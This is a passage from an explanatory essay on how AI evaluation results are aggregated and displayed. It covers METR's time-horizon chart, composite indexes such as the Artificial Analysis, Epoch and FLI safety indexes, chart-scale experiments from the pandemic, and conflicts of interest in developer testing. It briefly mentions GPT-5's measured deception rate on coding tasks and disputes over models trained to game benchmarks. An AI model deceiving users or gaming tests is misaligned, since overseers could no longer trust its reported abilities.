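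The revision added some tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, and the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted predictions of very rapid change, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

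These results support the critics' view that the older tasks left out something important. They also show that models kept improving at automatically checkable work as the tasks got longer, so such work was not a temporary niche. A developer that wants to know whether AI could soon do its research needs both results, because a researcher must both choose good experiments and write the code for them.

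Human times are still uncertain for longer tasks. If an expert's estimate for a 40-hour task is as rough as those for the older tasks, the true length could easily be anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay the same for longer tasks, since the curve could flatten or steepen again.

"AI can finish a week's worth of human work" is also a mixed claim, because someone has to decide which work counts and how often a model must succeed before it "can" do that work.

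### Which choices depend on values

Some of the choices behind the chart are technical. Testing curves on tasks left out of the calculation shows which one predicts best, and timing more people would reduce the errors in the human times. Other choices have little effect on the horizons. Barry found that removing the shortest tasks, or changing the weight given to groups of similar tasks, moved them by less than 10%.

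Better statistics cannot determine which work the chart should cover. A software company may care only about code, while someone worried about AI taking over research will care about the judgment tasks too. Statistics also cannot determine whose time to count. If a company's own engineers are four times as fast as METR's freelancers (an invented figure), a model with a 12-hour horizon in freelancer time has a 3-hour horizon in engineer time. The 12-hour figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, and the 3-hour figure is more useful to one deciding which of its engineers' tasks to give to the model.

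The two kinds of choice overlap when the evidence leaves a wide range. Barry's correction for errors in the human times could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, but an evaluator who has to publish one number must pick a value. A security team that fears missing a dangerous model has reason to assume a small correction, while a manager deciding how much of a model's work can go unchecked has reason to assume a large one. Either could defend the assumption as a reasonable reading of the data, so it would help if they also said which mistake they were trying to avoid.

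## How indexes and scorecards weigh unlike things

METR's chart covers one kind of result, but many indexes and scorecards combine results that have no common unit, such as a model's programming skill and how often it answers "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, into what statisticians call a composite score. A publisher can change which model or company comes first by combining the same results differently.

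### From separate scores to one grade

The publisher of an index first chooses its components, and so decides for readers what matters. The components' labels can mislead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* discusses evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so an index with separate safety and capability components may count some of the same ability twice.

The publisher then gives each component a weight. Imagine two models with these scores out of 100:

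| Model | Coding | Factual accuracy | Resistance to misuse | Average, equal weights | Average, coding counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 40 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 67.5 |

Model B wins with equal weights, but model A wins if coding gets double weight. The two tie on accuracy, so their order depends only on the relative weights of coding and resistance to misuse. Model A leads when the weight on coding is more than four thirds of the weight on resistance. A software company with its own safeguards could reasonably choose a higher ratio, and a school could choose a lower one.

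Equal weights are also a choice. They treat ten points of coding as worth ten points of resistance to misuse. The result also depends on how the publisher divides the subject. If it splits coding into "writing code" and "fixing code", and each model gets its old coding score on both, model A wins with equal weights on all four components.

Before averaging, the publisher has to put the scores on one scale, which can change the weights without anyone saying so. Suppose A and B have the highest and lowest scores in both coding and resistance, and the publisher rescales each test so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. A's 30-point lead in coding and B's 40-point lead in resistance both become 100 points, so with equal weights the models now tie.

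Adding scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose model C scores 96 for coding, 95 for accuracy and 22 for resistance to misuse, while model D scores 70 on all three. C wins on the average, by 71 to 70. If the publisher ranks models by their worst component, as the CDC's county map did with its two indicators, D wins by 70 to 22. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises low scores more than the average does but still counts the others. It gives C about 59 and D 70.

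Scoring a model by its worst component suits dangers that an attacker can choose between, because strength elsewhere does nothing to stop someone who has found the weak point. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found strong results on standard safety benchmarks alongside worst-case safety rates below 6%. However, the rule gives a developer no credit for improving anything else, and one faulty test can decide the result. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, instead averages six tests of risky behaviour into a Risk Index from 0 to 100 (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). One test measures how useful a model is for answering sensitive virology questions, and another measures overconfidence on a hard exam. Because the index is an average, a model can offset a worse result on the first test by improving on the second.

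Data can inform the weights but can't fully determine them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying how often a model complies with a type of harmful request by how often real users make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused about 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common. Multiplying the paper's figures gives about 1 bad answer on self-harm per 100,000 queries, and about 900 on sexual content. A publisher that only counts bad answers would worry mostly about sexual content, but one that considers a bad answer on self-harm a thousand times as harmful would worry slightly more about self-harm. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of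 those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Finally, the publisher may convert the total score into a grade, which means deciding how good is good enough. Grading also makes a small difference near a boundary look large and hides larger differences within a grade.

### The countries ranked best prepared for a pandemic

The first *Global Health Security Index* came out in October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries on 140 questions. These covered how well each country could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, as well as its health system, international commitments, and political and environmental risks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. On 26 February 2020, President Trump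 held up the ranking at a White House briefing. By the end of 2021, both countries had recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries.

Averaging hid a serious weakness in the United States' results. The country ranked first for its health system, but within that category it scored 25.3 for access to healthcare, which put it 175th. Scoring each country by its worst component would have exposed this weakness, but it would also have given almost every country a very low score.

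Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index with OECD countries' pandemic responses and concluded that it did not predict them. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had a greater burden of COVID-19. Both findings are weaker evidence against the index than they seem, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease, and better systems for recording those deaths.

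Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped to produce the index, tried to correct for both problems. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and adjusted for each country's age structure and income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. But the result did not hold when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths. In *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) also adjusted for differences between countries, and found no meaningful link between the index and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. They did find that greater trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

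The adjusted studies are fairer to the index and give it some support as a rough guide to preparedness across the world, but they do not justify relying on the order of the top two countries. The index mostly measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and laws. It could not show whether leaders would use them well or the public would cooperate.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

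Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted composites. The current version, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company calls the result a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence", which is a mixed claim. The tests are primarily in English and text-based, and the company reports multilingual ability separately.

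One test of factual knowledge supplies two components of the index: accuracy, weighted at 10%, and not hallucinating (roughly, admitting ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer), weighted at 5%. One extra percentage point of accuracy therefore makes up for two extra points of hallucination. A hospital probably shouldn't accept that trade-off, even if a quiz player might.

Other weights are harder to see because they come from how scores are converted to a common scale. AA-Briefcase, a test built around business projects, gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises when the model beats others. The company converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 90 points above its predecessor's, and that difference is worth about 0.7 points in the whole index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled its effect without changing the test's official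 weight of 15%.

GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026 show how much a new version of an index can change the comparison between models. Seo (2026) reports in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, a Korean news article, that Astra first scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics took this as a sign that the index was missing real progress. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, in which Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points. In version 4.3, released days later, Astra led by 6 points and tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Together, the two updates added four tests, including a harder edition of an existing one, and Astra led on three of them.

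The company had good reasons for the changes. Models were scoring close to the maximum on one of the old tests, and the new versions relied more on private questions, which developers cannot train on. The company had also been planning version 5 for months, and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Nothing suggests that it changed the tests to help OpenAI. But readers who saw only the two headline results could have concluded either that Astra was no better than its predecessor or that it was tied for best in the world.

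Some version changes have little effect, as when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade several tests in August and the rankings stayed largely the same. The category weights have changed more. Work done by AI agents counted for 25% of the index in January, 34% in June and 30% in September, then 25% again in October, when the company renamed the category "knowledge work". Artificial Analysis reported at that point that the gap between the leading model and the best open model, meaning one whose trained parameters are publicly available, had widened from 3 points to 12. A government that wanted to know whether open models were catching up would have to find out how much of that change came from the new tests.

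Seo reports that South Korea used the index in a competition between national AI models. The entrant with the highest index score, 47, was eliminated on the overall assessment, amid a dispute about whether developers were training models to do well on benchmarks at the expense of general ability.

Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for professions such as law, medicine and finance, weighting each capability by how often it appears in that kind of work, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. The separate weights reflect readers' different needs, but frequency is an imperfect guide to importance, because a doctor may rarely face an emergency but badly need the right answer in one.

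On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Whoever sets that balance has to decide how bad it is to answer a harmful request compared with refusing a harmless one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids choosing weights by fitting a statistical model to scores from 41 benchmarks. It is similar to the item-response model that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, but treats each whole benchmark as one exam question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

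expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. This lets Epoch compare two models even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests.

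Epoch AI acknowledges that values on this scale are abstract, so it also shows what each value implies for particular benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, a 2-point lead on the index means a score about 4 percentage points higher on WeirdML and about 10 points higher on ARC-AGI.

With this method, nobody has to decide that coding is worth 25%, but some benchmarks still get more weight than others. A benchmark gets more weight if it separates models sharply and its results fit the general pattern. That is a sensible way to estimate a single underlying ability. But a test of something unusual, such as willingness to admit mistakes, would get little weight if its results did not follow the others, however much readers cared about it.

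People still choose which benchmarks go into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's full index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. When Epoch used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable led by 167 to 164. A general index with more software tests could have put Fable first, even without hand-picked weights. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's creators says Epoch plans to let users who disagree with its selection choose their own benchmarks.

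### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies instead of models. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

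It uses the American scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3, a B− 2.7 and a D− 0.7. The published overall grades are consistent with rounding down, so a company has to reach a grade's full value to receive it. The table compares these grades with two alternatives.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Rounded to the nearest grade | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
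| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

One of the Institute's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding to the nearest grade instead of down would leave only Mistral failing, while grading each company by its worst domain would fail six. OpenAI's fall from C+ in the previous edition to C also depends on the rounding, since its score was 0.02 short of a C+. Rounding down is a choice about how strict to be, and it makes sense if a grade should certify a minimum standard.

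Weighting domains equally can still weight their indicators unequally. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so if the graders weigh indicators evenly within a domain, one in existential safety counts two and a half times as much as one in information sharing. If the Institute instead weighted each domain by its number of indicators, Anthropic's total would rise to roughly 2.8, a B−, because it did best in information sharing (B+) and worst in existential safety (D+). Someone who thinks that preparing for extreme risks matters more than everything else would want to give existential safety more weight, not less.

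Anthropic's first place is much more robust than its grade. It led five of the six domains and was close behind OpenAI in the sixth, so only very lopsided weights would put another company first. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so small changes could easily swap their ranks.

Some indicators depend on contested values. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that considers a ban harmful would lose credit for saying so. Another indicator, new in this edition, is military use of AI. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", but someone who thinks AI companies should help to defend their countries might give credit for similar work.

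The choice of graders matters for the same reason. The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have publicly warned about existential risk from AI. A panel of consumer protection specialists might have graded the same evidence differently. The Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a mixture of As and Fs.

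Companies have objected that the graders see too little of their work. After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* that its approach to safety went well beyond what the report covered. The Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Four of the nine companies did not return its latest survey. The Institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, so a company with impressive documents could get a better grade than it deserves. The *Global Health Security Index* had a similar weakness when it gave countries credit for plans that their leaders did not carry out well.

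### Why publish a composite at all

Few people have time to read nine sets of benchmark results, let alone 37 indicators for each of nine companies. Buyers and legislators need a summary, and if none is published they will make up their own, perhaps from whichever result was in the news. Developers also have an incentive to advertise the tests on which they did best. An outside publisher that uses the same components and weights for everyone makes such selection harder, and critics can examine its weights, which they can't do with a buyer's general impression.

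People make their own composites even when published ones exist. A personal web page, *llm benchmarks*, combines the Artificial Analysis index with two other sets of scores in the proportions 40, 40 and 20, then adds the Epoch index with a weight that shrinks as its margin of error grows. The method is careful, but the ranking still depends on every choice the original publishers made. If Artificial Analysis changes its coding tests, this ranking could change too, and readers would have to examine the tests inside the Artificial Analysis index to find out why.

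The case for a composite is strongest when most reasonable weights give the same order, as with Anthropic's first place, and weaker when the order depends on a few points between models with different strengths. In September, Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied and Epoch put Astra slightly ahead, but a company choosing a model for programming would have learned more from Epoch's software scores, where Fable came first.

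## Whether chart scales, colours and error bars change what readers conclude

Whoever publishes a score can make the same gap between two models look small or large by changing where the chart's axis starts. Researchers ran several experiments on whether such design choices change what readers conclude during the pandemic, when newspapers and governments were publishing COVID-19 charts every day and drawing them in different ways.

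### One outbreak on two axes

A linear axis gives equal increases equal height, so the step from 100 deaths to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 300. On a logarithmic axis, height depends on the ratio between two values, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400.

In a hypothetical outbreak, total deaths double every week until the fifth week and then grow more slowly. The linear chart below uses 1 cm for every 100 deaths, and the logarithmic chart uses 4 cm for every doubling.

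| Week | Total deaths | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 200 | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| 3 | 400 | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| 4 | 800 | 8 cm | 12 cm |
| 5 | 1,600 | 16 cm | 16 cm |
| 6 | 2,400 | 24 cm | 18.3 cm |

The outbreak killed 800 people in the fifth week and another 800 in the sixth. The linear chart makes this easy to see, because its line rises 8 cm in both weeks. On the logarithmic chart, the line rises 4 cm and then 2.3 cm, so a careless reader might think fewer people died in the sixth week. But the logarithmic chart is better for seeing whether the outbreak is slowing down, because its line is straight while total deaths double every week and bends as soon as they stop doubling. The linear chart's line is equally steep in both weeks, so it doesn't show the slowdown.

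### Which axis people understand better

In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents a chart of total American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). About half saw a linear axis and the rest saw a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. Their regressions imply that about 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly.

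Some participants may have remembered the answer from the news, so the researchers asked a similar question about a made-up infection. This time about 92% of the linear group answered correctly, but only 10% of the logarithmic group did. Because 10% is far worse than guessing, most people in the logarithmic group were probably making the same mistake, taking a shallower line to mean a smaller increase.

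These are very large differences, but the question was about how many more people had died, which a linear axis shows directly. If it had been about when deaths were growing by the larger percentage, the logarithmic group would have had the advantage. The experiment is strong evidence that people misread logarithmic charts when they want to know amounts. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' recommendation that the media use linear charts by default, because the public sometimes needs to know growth rates.

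Romano and colleagues also asked for a forecast of total deaths one week later. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave a number within the likely range from a standard statistical model, roughly 49,000 to 63,000. The actual total was 54,256. The logarithmic group's forecasts were higher on average.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found the opposite. They studied exponential growth bias, which *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes as a tendency to expect the same amount of growth in each period when the amounts are actually increasing. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. People underestimated most when the chart had a linear axis that ran up to 10,000 cases, which squeezed the early curve into the bottom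 tenth of the chart. With a logarithmic axis, their forecasts were about right for the slowest-growing epidemic, and how high the axis ran made no difference.

The two results are compatible because the epidemics were at different stages. In the week that Romano and colleagues asked about, American deaths rose by about 2,200 a day, or less than 5% a day. When the daily increase is fairly steady, readers can forecast well by extending the curve on a linear chart in a straight line. The imaginary epidemics were still growing by more than 20% a day, and at that stage extending a straight line works better on a logarithmic chart. Hutzler and colleagues had also explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers beforehand, which would have helped.

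A map can mislead in the same way if it shows something other than what the reader wants to know. *Exposure to Common Geographic COVID-19 Prevalence Maps and Public Knowledge, Risk Perceptions* (Thorpe, Scherer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,676 American adults saw one of six published maps or no map. On a knowledge scale from 0 to 1, people who saw a map of total cases scored 0.60 on questions about totals, while people who saw a map of cases per person scored 0.46. On questions about cases per person, the first group scored 0.42 and the second 0.56. People who saw no map also scored 0.60 on total cases, so seeing the wrong map may have been worse than seeing none.

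### Whether the axis changes what people want

Romano and colleagues also concluded that the axis changed people's policy preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In a simple comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly in support for closing non-essential businesses, willingness to wear masks, or support for a tax to pay for masks. The linear group wanted businesses to stay closed 2.3 days longer, which could easily be chance. It was also slightly more worried about the health crisis, but not significantly so at the usual 5% level.

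The researchers found differences in all the policy answers only after adjusting for other variables. The 2.3-day difference, for example, became 17 days. Some of the adjustments were harmless, such as the one for sex, but others were for answers people gave after seeing the chart, including how worried they were, whether they had understood it and what they predicted.

This second kind of adjustment can create a difference that the chart did not cause. The simple comparison is fair because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Adjusting for understanding instead compares people who gave the same answer. In groups of 1,000, about 920 people shown the linear chart and 100 shown the logarithmic chart would have answered the question about the made-up infection correctly. The 100 who did so with the harder chart are probably unusually good with numbers, and such people might want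 different policies whichever chart they saw.

The adjusted results are also mixed. The linear group wanted closures to last longer, but supported them less strongly and would wear masks less often. Romano and colleagues suggest that people who see a logarithmic line flatten think the peak has come, and so favour strict measures now and an early end to them. That could be right, but it is a conjecture that their experiment did not test.

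In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,500 Canadians to see a linear chart of cases, a logarithmic chart or no chart. They then asked participants how strongly they supported the instruction to stay at home, and when the government would let nearly everyone go back to work. The three groups gave essentially the same answers.

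The researchers suggest that Canadians may already have had firm opinions about the crisis, or may have seen so many charts of both kinds that they learned nothing new from one more. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The scale also left little room for an effect, since 54% of respondents gave the stay-at-home instruction the maximum score of 10. Because Sevi and colleagues did not test whether people understood the charts, their result does not contradict the large differences in comprehension that Romano and colleagues found.

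Later research is mixed on preferences too. Romano and colleagues report that another American study, done by Ryan and Evers a week after theirs, did find an effect on policy views. In the map experiment, however, the type of map did not significantly affect how people saw their own risk or whether they intended to follow official guidance. As in Canada, intentions had little room to rise, because the average was already 86 out of 100.

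*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) asked people in Britain to imagine getting a personal result showing a 12% risk of dying if they caught the virus. The result appeared as a mark on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The mark was higher on the logarithmic scale, which the researchers expected to make the risk seem greater. The choice of scale made no significant difference to perceived risk, worry or how well people felt they understood the result, perhaps because they could read the number. Writing the number as "120 out of 1000" instead of 12% did make the risk seem greater, raising the average rating from 36 to 43.

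A designer who knows this can choose the format that worries people more or the one that worries them less, and that choice is a value judgment. Freeman and colleagues asked 2,500 people whether a national risk calculator should just inform people or try to change their behaviour. About 63% leaned towards changing behaviour, and 61% of those (about 38% of everyone asked) wanted the calculator to make people more cautious.

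### Colours and categories

Colour can exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Red and blue states*, Furrer, Schloss and colleagues (2023) asked 505 Americans to estimate how eight closely contested states would vote. Some saw a map in two solid colours, and others saw one with lighter and darker shades of them. The researchers had assigned the colours to the states at random and did not explain them, but people who saw solid colours still predicted a bigger gap between the two groups of states. This happened with orange and green as well as with red and blue, so the effect came from sorting the states into two groups and did not depend on the usual party colours.

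The experiment was about elections, and its participants had little information besides the colours, whereas a risk map usually has a key that explains its levels. Still, the finding suggests that when the CDC recoloured its county map in 2022, readers may have overestimated the difference between neighbouring counties on either side of a cut-off.

Red-to-green tables of AI risks or companies could have the same effect. If someone coloured the Future of Life Institute's company grades green for a pass and red for a fail, Alibaba Cloud (0.87) would be green and xAI (0.65) would be red. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) would both be green, although their scores are further apart. A gradual scale would show both gaps accurately, but a hurried reader would not see which companies had failed.

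There is only weak evidence for the common assumption that red is alarming in itself. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* reviews experiments on whether people do worse on a test after briefly seeing red. In the main group of these experiments, 28 of the 50 results showed no effect and 7 were mixed. Experiments on risk and impulsive decisions also gave inconsistent results.

Many organisations also use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested such grids in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total and found that they were not always better than plain text. When the steps on a scale were unequal, people understood the grid better if the labels reflected that. For example, if each impact level means ten times as many deaths as the one below,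 the labels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are more informative than 1, 2, 3 and 4. AI developers could apply this to their capability levels, since names such as "High" and "Critical" don't show how much worse one is than the other.

### How people misread METR's chart

METR's time-horizon chart shows how long people take to do tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, and about a year later Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours. On a linear axis with 1 cm per hour, their points are 1 cm and 12 cm above the baseline. On a logarithmic axis that starts at one second and uses 1 cm per doubling, they are 11.8 cm and 15.4 cm above it. The last year's progress appears as a sudden jump on the linear axis but as the continuation of a long rise on the logarithmic one.

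People describe the chart both as an upward curve and as a straight line. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) describes a "line swooshing upward". *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, on the researchers' surprise at finding "such a straight line".

The axis also affects how uncertain the estimates look. Kwa (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On the linear chart, this model's error bar would be almost 19 cm long, more than the height the chart would need to show the points alone. On the logarithmic chart it would be about 3.5 cm, and a reader could easily overlook how wide a range it covers.

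A straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth, and it becomes a steep curve on a linear axis. In May 2026, after METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, the AI critic Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the alarm on social media was unjustified. A commenter on the post got the axes backwards, claiming that the logarithmic axis made steady progress look exponential and that a linear one would show only "steady incremental gains".

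Most of the documented misreadings are unrelated to the axis. Many people forget, for example, that the usual figure is for a 50% success rate. The Star's article describes the chart as tracking the length of task that AI can complete "reliably", even though the AI fails half the time at that length. Marcus points out that METR's 80% version looks much less dramatic. He also disputes the complaint that Mythos had "broken" the chart by becoming too capable for its tasks, since the same tasks would still be challenging if 80% success were required.

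Other readers forget which tasks METR used. The tasks mostly involve software, but Marcus complains in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts applied the result to tasks in general. The first myth on Thompson's list is that the chart measures whether AI can take over all human jobs. METR has tried to prevent such mistakes with a Q&A beside the chart, which explains that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review attributed the frequent misinterpretation to the measures' complexity. Adding "50%" and "software tasks" to the chart's title would probably help more than changing its axis.

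Readers also extend the line into the future, which a logarithmic axis makes easy. In the experiment by Hutzler and colleagues, this improved people's forecasts, but only because the imaginary epidemics kept growing almost as fast as before. Nobody knows whether time horizons will do the same. Marcus compares assuming they will to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling it until college. Naam also checked the original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that relied on rapid growth in time horizons, and found that its horizons at 80% success were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

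The Star reports that optimists, people worried about AI safety and company executives have all found support for their views in the chart. Sceptics did the same with a METR trial from 2025, in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster but were 19% slower. METR later estimated that AI was by then probably speeding them up by about 20%. This fits Sevi and colleagues' suggestion that people with firm opinions are hard to persuade, but anecdotes cannot show what these readers would have believed without the charts.

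### The bars at the GPT-5 launch

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a live broadcast that included bar charts with bar heights that did not match their labels. A chart of programming test scores labelled GPT-5 without extended reasoning at 52.8% and an older model, o3, at 69.1%, but GPT-5's bar was taller. The bar for another older model, GPT-4o, was as tall as o3's, although it was labelled 30.8%. A second chart labelled GPT-5's rate of deception on coding tasks at 50% and o3's at 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter.

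The programming chart had correct labels but incorrect bars, while the deception chart had an incorrect label, since OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Viewers could not have avoided being misled by always trusting the labels or always trusting the bars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the mistake the same day. These were plain errors rather than defensible choices of emphasis, and critics could spot them because the numbers were printed on the bars.

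Omissions from a chart are harder to notice. The GPT-5 launch charts had no error bars, as is common in such announcements. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the programming test, 5.8 points above o3. The test has about 500 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about four points either way. Error bars would have shown two overlapping ranges, roughly 71% to 79% and 65% to 73%.

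Some viewers would then have concluded that the models were tied, which could also be wrong. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would have raised or lowered both scores together. The lead can therefore be more certain than the separate error bars suggest. Kwa makes the same point about comparing models on METR's chart, though he still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A developer could show how certain the lead is by putting an error bar on the difference between the scores.

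### What readers of AI charts conclude

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI evaluation results drawn in different ways and compared their conclusions. None of the pandemic experiments described above tested error bars. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists, who all distrusted public rankings of AI models but still used them as a rough guide. They mostly chose models on colleagues' advice. The paper recommends controlled experiments on how to design such rankings. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a display that lets users choose which kinds of prompt matter to them and see how the ranking changes. Their small study suggests that people find this more transparent, but it does not establish that they choose better models.

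The pandemic experiments are therefore the best guide available. Judging by them, the axis and the choice of quantity will probably affect how well people understand an AI chart, since reading an axis takes the same skill whatever the subject. A different axis is much less certain to change anyone's view of whether to release or regulate a model. Sevi and colleagues' two explanations could both apply to AI researchers, who have seen METR's chart many times and have strong opinions about it, but neither would apply to a legislator who first sees it in a briefing. The way a chart is drawn might therefore influence that legislator more than it influenced Canadians in April 2020.

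## Where the comparison with pandemics holds and where it fails

Lessons from pandemic modelling about chart axes and colours apply to AI fairly easily, because the same kinds of people read both sorts of chart. Lessons about who should make the value judgments depend more on circumstances, such as who bears the consequences of a mistake and how soon anyone notices it.

### Who does the evaluating

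Britain's pandemic modellers worked mainly at universities and public health bodies. Mistakes could hurt their careers, but they had no product whose sales depended on the results. An AI developer usually runs the most important tests of its own model, and a bad result can delay a release that would earn it money.

This conflict of interest can change a verdict even if the developer reports every score honestly. Suppose a miss would harm society 99 times as much as a false alarm, so that the cut-off for acting is a 1% probability of danger. The developer bears all the harm from a false alarm, in lost sales, but perhaps only a tenth of the harm from a miss. If it counted only its own losses, a miss would be 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and it would not act until the probability reached about 9%.

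Pandemic modellers had a milder version of the problem. They depended on the government to use their work, and some put off modelling lockdowns because they doubted ministers would accept such a policy. But ministers would answer to voters if the danger was underestimated, so they had more reason than an AI developer does to want to hear bad news.

Outside evaluators help, but most need the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models.

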